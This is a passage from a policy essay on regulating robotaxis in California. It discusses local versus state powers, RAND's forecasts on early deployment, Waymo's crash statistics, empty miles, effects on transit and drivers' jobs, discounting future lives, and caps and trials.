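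Local bodies can also have their own interests. MTS regulates taxis and runs public transport, so robotaxis would compete with services it is responsible for. Its warning about blocked tracks still deserves an answer because riders would suffer. Its defence of the taxi trade needs more scrutiny because protecting drivers' livelihoods may leave people who would prefer a different ride worse off.

### The case for local control

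City staff know things that a state agency may never learn, such as which junction floods, where school buses turn and which streets fill with people after a fireworks show. Cities also deal with the consequences, since local police and firefighters have to get around stalled cars and residents complain to city hall even when the city can do nothing.

The argument from consent is that people who live with a risk should have a say in whether to accept it. Neither a city council nor the state can speak for every resident, but residents can question the council at a meeting and vote it out over this issue. State voters choose their representatives based on hundreds of other matters, so someone in San Diego who objects to robotaxis has little chance of making them the deciding issue in a state election.

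A defender of state control could object that the same argument would let each neighbourhood, and then each street, refuse the fleet. But a right to be heard doesn't have to include a veto. A study like the one proposed in St. Paul could consider local concerns on their merits, which the commission's letter procedure can't do, while leaving the final decision to the state.

Uniformity does not require identical rules on every street. Drivers already cope with local parking limits and road closures because signs follow a common standard. A state could likewise define a few kinds of restriction in a digital format that every operator's software can read, and let cities decide where to use them.

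### Matching powers to decisions

A useful principle is to give each decision to the smallest body that covers most of the people affected and can judge the evidence. Following it in California would leave some powers where they are and move others.

| Decision | Who mostly decides now | Who seems best placed |
|---|---|---|
| How cars drive and rank hazards | Operator, with a DMV permit | State or federal regulator, testing the cars' behaviour |
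| Whether cars use freeways or drive in storms | Operator and DMV | DMV |
| Pickup points, trolley crossings and planned events | Operator | City, within state limits |
| Fares and empty miles | Operator | Operator, with charges set by a regional or state body |
| Minimum service in each district | Operator | Regional body |

A state or national regulator should set the rules for driving behaviour because the same software drives in every city. It would make no sense for San Diego to rank construction zones above other hazards and for Los Angeles to do the reverse. San Francisco's proposed staged permits would give more weight to local disruption, but a state or federal agency could impose the same limits. Britain's single safety standard applies this approach nationally.

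It is harder to decide which level of government should set minimum service. The commission's approval lets Waymo operate in 18 counties but doesn't require it to serve any particular district. If one city ordered the fleet to meet 60 percent of requests in every district, the operator might take the extra cars from a neighboring town. A regional body could see the effects on both places. It would also have to decide how much worse service can get in one place to improve it in another, so it should include representatives of the places that stand to lose.

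Taxi jobs are hard to place in the table. Local people bear the losses, but a city that blocks a cheaper or safer service to prevent them harms riders. The state can spread the cost of helping displaced drivers over more taxpayers, while a city is more likely to know who needs the help. Whoever decides would have to examine how many jobs are at risk, which never happened with San Diego's protest.

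A council with limited powers could still effectively ban robotaxis by closing every kerb to them. The state could let operators appeal against such limits and require the council to show what problem each one addresses. Both sides would then need the same evidence, including records of where cars have stalled and for how long. Waymo voluntarily published its figures for the power cut, but maintains that the stoppage data in its regular reports are confidential.

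## How to count effects that take decades

Some effects of a fleet policy will arrive long after the officials who chose it have left office. A fleet that starts this year could make the roads safer in 2050, but by then it could also have drawn so many riders off the buses that many lines no longer run. In the four-policy example, the long-term well-being score stands for effects like these. Officials need to know how reliable forecasts of such effects are, and how much a distant gain should count against a loss next month.

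### The case for starting early

The best-known long-term forecast supports allowing driverless cars early. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They found that, over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths and in some cases led to more than half a million additional deaths.

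In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), Kalra and Groves explain that the user supplies the assumptions. These cover how much people would drive without driverless cars, how safe other cars will become, how fast driverless cars will spread and how much extra driving they will cause. The user also says how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model then works out each year's deaths with and without driverless cars. In essence,

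deaths = human-driven miles × human death rate + driverless miles × driverless death rate.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two cases:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
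| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Buyers adopt the safer cars faster, but not fast enough to make up for the wait. Kalra and Groves also expect cars to improve faster the more they drive, so the early cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035, five years before the others go on sale.

In all 500 scenarios that RAND examined, releasing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long term than waiting, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term. The model's inputs are assumptions rather than predictions, so these results shouldn't be counted as 500 pieces of evidence. If developers could make the cars nearly perfect in three years using simulation and small test fleets, waiting would lose far fewer lives than if it took them 20 years. Kalra, who co-wrote the study, was married to the president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, though RAND says this had no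 influence on the work.

### What the safety record shows

Waymo's cars have since driven far enough to test part of this argument. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
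| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93 percent and those involving cyclists by 86 percent. The company did the analysis itself, but peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and anyone can download the data.

Measured by injuries, Waymo's cars have already passed RAND's 75 percent threshold, with a fleet of only a few thousand. A city considering Waymo therefore no longer has to choose between slightly safer cars now and much safer ones later, at least on the kinds of street Waymo measured. It may still face that choice with a newer operator.

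The comparison group is everyone who drives on similar streets in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. The figures therefore don't show how Waymo compares with the careful and competent driver in Britain's standard, which would be a more demanding comparison. The fact that Waymo's cars are newer explains little of the gap. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 percent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 percent lower than for recent human-driven models.

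Nor do empty cars explain most of it. Their airbags still go off, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

The figures leave out freeways, where the DMV banned Waymo's cars in November, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because its cars have driven too few miles. At the rate used in San Francisco's permit proposal, 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had three or four fatalities over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that proving reliability on deaths and injuries could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

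To match police records, Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touches its car. If a robotaxi stops in the road and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves that crash out.

### How a backlash could reverse the result

Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry, even if the car was relatively safe, and that this might lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the best time to introduce driverless cars was probably when they were somewhere between slightly safer than human drivers and nearly perfect.

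Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early start would save 100 lives a year for ten years and 1,000 a year for the next twenty, or 21,000 in all. Waiting ten years would save nobody in that time and then 1,000 a year for twenty years, or 20,000. The early start would therefore save 1,000 more lives if there were no backlash. If a backlash against the early cars wiped out the benefit of five of the later years, 5,000 fewer lives would be saved. Assuming that waiting would avoid a backlash, the early start is better only if the chance of one is below 20 percent.

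Most people have formed their opinion of driverless cars without riding in one. Only 5 percent of US adults had ridden in one by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) cites a survey in which 13 percent of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 61 percent said they would be afraid to ride in one.

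Press reports often give crash counts instead of rates. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) says that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes reported in California by 19 November. That total doesn't show how far the cars drove, who was at fault or whether anyone was hurt.

Fear of job losses could also cause a backlash. The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) describes a study of 4,631 US adults, about 85 percent of whom expected widespread driverless cars to cause job losses. More than 70 percent thought the cars were a bad idea for society or weren't sure.

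### Traffic, transit and emissions

Empty driving is the best-measured side effect. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* analyses 86 million miles that Waymo reported in California from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars carried a passenger for about 54 percent of those miles. The share was 36 percent in the first month and levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. Hubbard's figures put it at 52 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so a larger fleet hasn't yet solved the problem.

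How much traffic this adds depends on what the robotaxis replace. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40 percent of miles in ordinary ride-hailing are also empty, which would make the difference small. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found a larger difference. According to Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026), Waymo's cars in California drove 0.71 empty miles for every passenger mile, while Uber, Lyft and similar cars in New York drove 0.49, so Waymo's total driving per passenger mile was 14.8 percent higher. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the two states.

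The same report projected that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day in New York if they replaced no existing taxi trips. In California, Waymo's cars are parked for about 58 percent of the time they are empty. If they could park for only 25 percent of that time in New York, they would drive roughly another 62,000 miles a day. Waymo replied that its empty driving is decreasing and that its cars would make up only a fraction of the city's ride-hailing fleet.

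The strongest measurements of effects on transit come from ride-hailing with human drivers. 48 Hills (2024) reports that researchers used an app to track 9,600 people in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and San Diego. More than half of the ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking, cycling or carpooling, or created new vehicle miles. They replaced transit most often.

Robotaxis may be adding rides in a similar way. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) found that Uber trips fell at almost the same rate among riders who took up Waymo and those who didn't, while the adopters' total rides rose. But the study covered only 268 adopters, all unusually heavy users, and the receipts it used don't show whether someone would otherwise have taken the bus.

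The safety benefit of robotaxis also depends on what they replace. Comparing the fleet's miles with the human driving it replaces shows whether it prevents crashes. A Waymo has 18 percent as many injury crashes per mile as a human driver, and 54 percent of its miles carry a passenger, so it has about a third as many injury crashes per passenger mile as a human driver has per mile. The fleet therefore prevents injury crashes if more than about a third of its passenger miles replace miles that someone would have driven. If robotaxi riders resemble California's ride-hailing users, just under half of whom would have gone by car or taxi, the fleet meets this threshold, but by a smaller margin than one would expect from its 82 percent lower crash rate per mile. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase overall traffic by more than 80 percent before it caused a net increase in crashes.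 Total traffic is the wrong test, because a small fleet whose riders all came from trains would add crashes while barely changing it.

Evidence on emissions relies more on simulation. *Modeling of Mobility and Energy Policies in an Agent-Based Framework* (2026) simulated the Chicago region in 2050 and found that electrifying vehicles barely changed how far people drove. An electric fleet can therefore cut exhaust emissions without easing congestion. At Waymo's share of empty miles, an electric fleet also uses nearly twice as much electricity per passenger mile as it would with no empty driving.

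Driverless vehicles could instead bring people to transit. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) studies shuttles that take people to and from stations in Atlanta. Safety rules stop human drivers from using the dispatch app between stops, so a shuttle may have to double back for a new passenger. A driverless shuttle could change its route at once.

### Drivers' jobs

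The clearest measured loss is among taxi drivers in Wuhan, where Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxi service. Yu and colleagues collected more than 200,000 daily records of drivers' incomes and compared changes over time between affected and unaffected groups. They estimate that robotaxis reduced average daily income by 10.9 percent in the short run. Drivers also reported longer hours, more stress and lower job satisfaction.

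The American evidence is mixed. Gridwise Analytics (2026), a data company, reported that ride-hailing drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.3 percent in five cities with robotaxis between early 2024 and late 2025, compared with 2.6 percent nationwide. Its later report, *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, found that San Francisco drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years earlier, while the platforms' fees per trip fell by almost half. Gridwise says it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other causes. Earnings per quarter can also rise because drivers work longer hours, and the figure excludes anyone who has stopped driving.

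Human drivers may keep part of the market for a long time. In *Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits* (2026), a paper with funding from Lyft, Truslow and Higgins point out that an operator pays for its cars whether or not they are busy. If a city needs 600 cars at noon and 1,000 on a Friday evening, the operator might buy 600 and leave the remaining evening trips to people with their own cars. That would protect part-time drivers better than full-time ones, who also depend on the quieter hours. In their executive summary, Truslow and Higgins expect full-time drivers to suffer most. According to *AVs in NYC* (Kaufman, Chow and colleagues, 2022), about 185,000 New Yorkers drove for a living at the time, and more than 90 percent of them were born abroad.

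### Whether later lives should count for less

When economists add up effects from different years, they usually discount the later ones. At a yearly rate *r*, saving *N* lives in *t* years counts as

*N* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

lives today. Saving 1,000 lives in 30 years counts as about 412 at 3 percent and about 131 at 7 percent, two rates that American agencies have traditionally used. If a city could save either 200 people now or 1,000 in 30 years, it would choose the 1,000 at 3 percent and the 200 at 7 percent. The choice changes at about 5.5 percent.

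Discounting can also change which of the four policies ranks first. Suppose the city gives efficiency a weight of 0.3 and the other criteria 0.175 each. The long-term scores describe effects 30 years away, and the other scores describe effects now.

| Policy | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Speed-first | 58.5 | 55.4 | **53.9** |
| Coverage-first | **64.0** | **56.8** | 53.4 |
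| Caution-first | 54.9 | 48.7 | 45.8 |
| Balanced | 58.1 | 52.8 | 50.2 |

An official who raised the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent would cut service in the worst-served district, even without changing the weights or mentioning fairness.

The main argument for discounting lives is that a city must discount them at the same rate as money, or it will keep putting off saving anyone. Suppose the city can save one life for $10 million, and money earns 3 percent a year after inflation. If it invests the $10 million for 30 years, it will have $24.3 million, enough to save 2.4 people at the same cost per life. If later lives count in full, it should wait, and in 30 years it will have the same reason to wait again.

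That argument depends on someone investing the money and later spending it on safety. A city that accepts a riskier fleet because it saves riders time has no such fund. The cost of saving a life may also rise in the meantime, which would weaken the case for waiting.

Another argument is that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. This is a good reason to discount money, but being richer doesn't make dying less bad. In fact, the dollar value analysts put on preventing a death rises with incomes. If it rose by 1 percent a year, the 1,000 lives would count as about 555 at a 3 percent discount rate, not 412.

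Forecasts also become less reliable further ahead. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that some new technology makes the fleet irrelevant, the chance that the fleet still matters after 30 years is about 55 percent. But officials can put that probability into the forecast, where others can dispute it, whereas a general discount rate applies the same doubt to every effect, even nearly certain ones.

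The argument against discounting lives is that a death is equally bad whenever it happens. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to value later enjoyments less merely because they come later. Many of the people who would die decades from now are already alive. With discounting, a child who is five today and dies on the road at 35 would count for less than half as much as a 35-year-old who dies today, though both lose the same years of life.

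RAND's totals give every life equal weight, regardless of the year. Where early release saves lives from the start, discounting can't reverse the result, but where it causes more deaths at first, a high enough discount rate could. A city can discount money and still report undiscounted deaths for each year, so readers can see when people are expected to die.

### Why it matters what a city can undo

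Discounting gives equal weight to two losses of the same size and date, even if one is much easier to reverse. An operator can change a dispatch rule in a day, but a bus network is much harder to bring back once the agency has sold the depots, the drivers have found other work and the passengers have bought cars.

A decline in transit ridership can cause further decline because, as Kaufman and colleagues note, transit funding depends on ridership. Suppose robotaxis take 10 percent of a network's riders, the agency cuts service to match, and the cut drives away another 5 percent of the original riders. If each further round of losses is half the size of the one before, the total approaches 20 percent. If every lost rider led to cuts that drove away another, the losses would never level off.

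A report from the MIT Mobility Initiative finds that San Francisco's transit system benefits even people who rarely or never use it, so they would also lose if it declined. But some lines may not be worth saving. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) suggests that robotaxis could compete on time and cost with infrequent suburban and rural services that have few riders.

Waiting for better information can be worthwhile when a mistake would be expensive to undo. If a plan has a 20 percent chance of causing damage that would cost $200 million to repair, the expected cost is $40 million, so a trial that would reliably reveal the problem is worth running even if it delays $8 million of benefits. If repairs would cost only $5 million, the expected cost is $1 million, and the city should go ahead with the plan and correct any mistake later.

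Waiting has permanent effects too. If a safer fleet starts a year late, people die in crashes it would have prevented. A city that keeps robotaxis out to protect its buses has to count those deaths as a harm of that policy.

### Caps, trials and reviews

San Francisco's permit proposal would cap the number of driverless cars while their safety is uncertain, and a city could also use a cap to protect its buses. New York could create one by adopting Kaufman and colleagues' proposal for a separate class of taxi licence for driverless cars, then limiting how many it issues. A cap would mean longer waits, higher fares and some extra crashes. At Waymo's rates, keeping 10 million robotaxi miles off the road would lead to about 14 more injury crashes if someone drove every one of those trips instead. Scarce licences also become valuable, which gives their holders a reason to oppose issuing more.

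A trial with an end date stops unless officials renew it, so opponents don't have to win a vote to end a bad one. But if a permit may last two years, operators are unlikely to build charging lots and households are unlikely to sell their cars, so the trial can miss the effects that take longest. The trial also needs similar districts without robotaxis for comparison. CoMotion reports in *Uber's AI anxiety* that Bay Area transit agencies already face severe cuts because ridership never recovered from the pandemic. Officials who only compared figures from before and after a trial could blame robotaxis for that decline.

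Under a scheduled review, the fleet keeps running unless officials act. This is cheaper and gives operators more certainty, but by then thousands of riders may depend on the service and the bus line may be gone. A city can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what would trigger a change. For example, the operator might have to stop adding cars if bus ridership in its districts fell 5 percentage points more than in similar districts elsewhere. The threshold should be high enough that ordinary variation doesn't trigger it.

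For a dispatch rule, a review every few months is probably enough. For a fleet that competes with a fragile bus network, the city could cap the fleet and raise the cap at each review if bus ridership has held up. Some people would wait longer for a safer ride, but the buses would still be running if the forecast was wrong.
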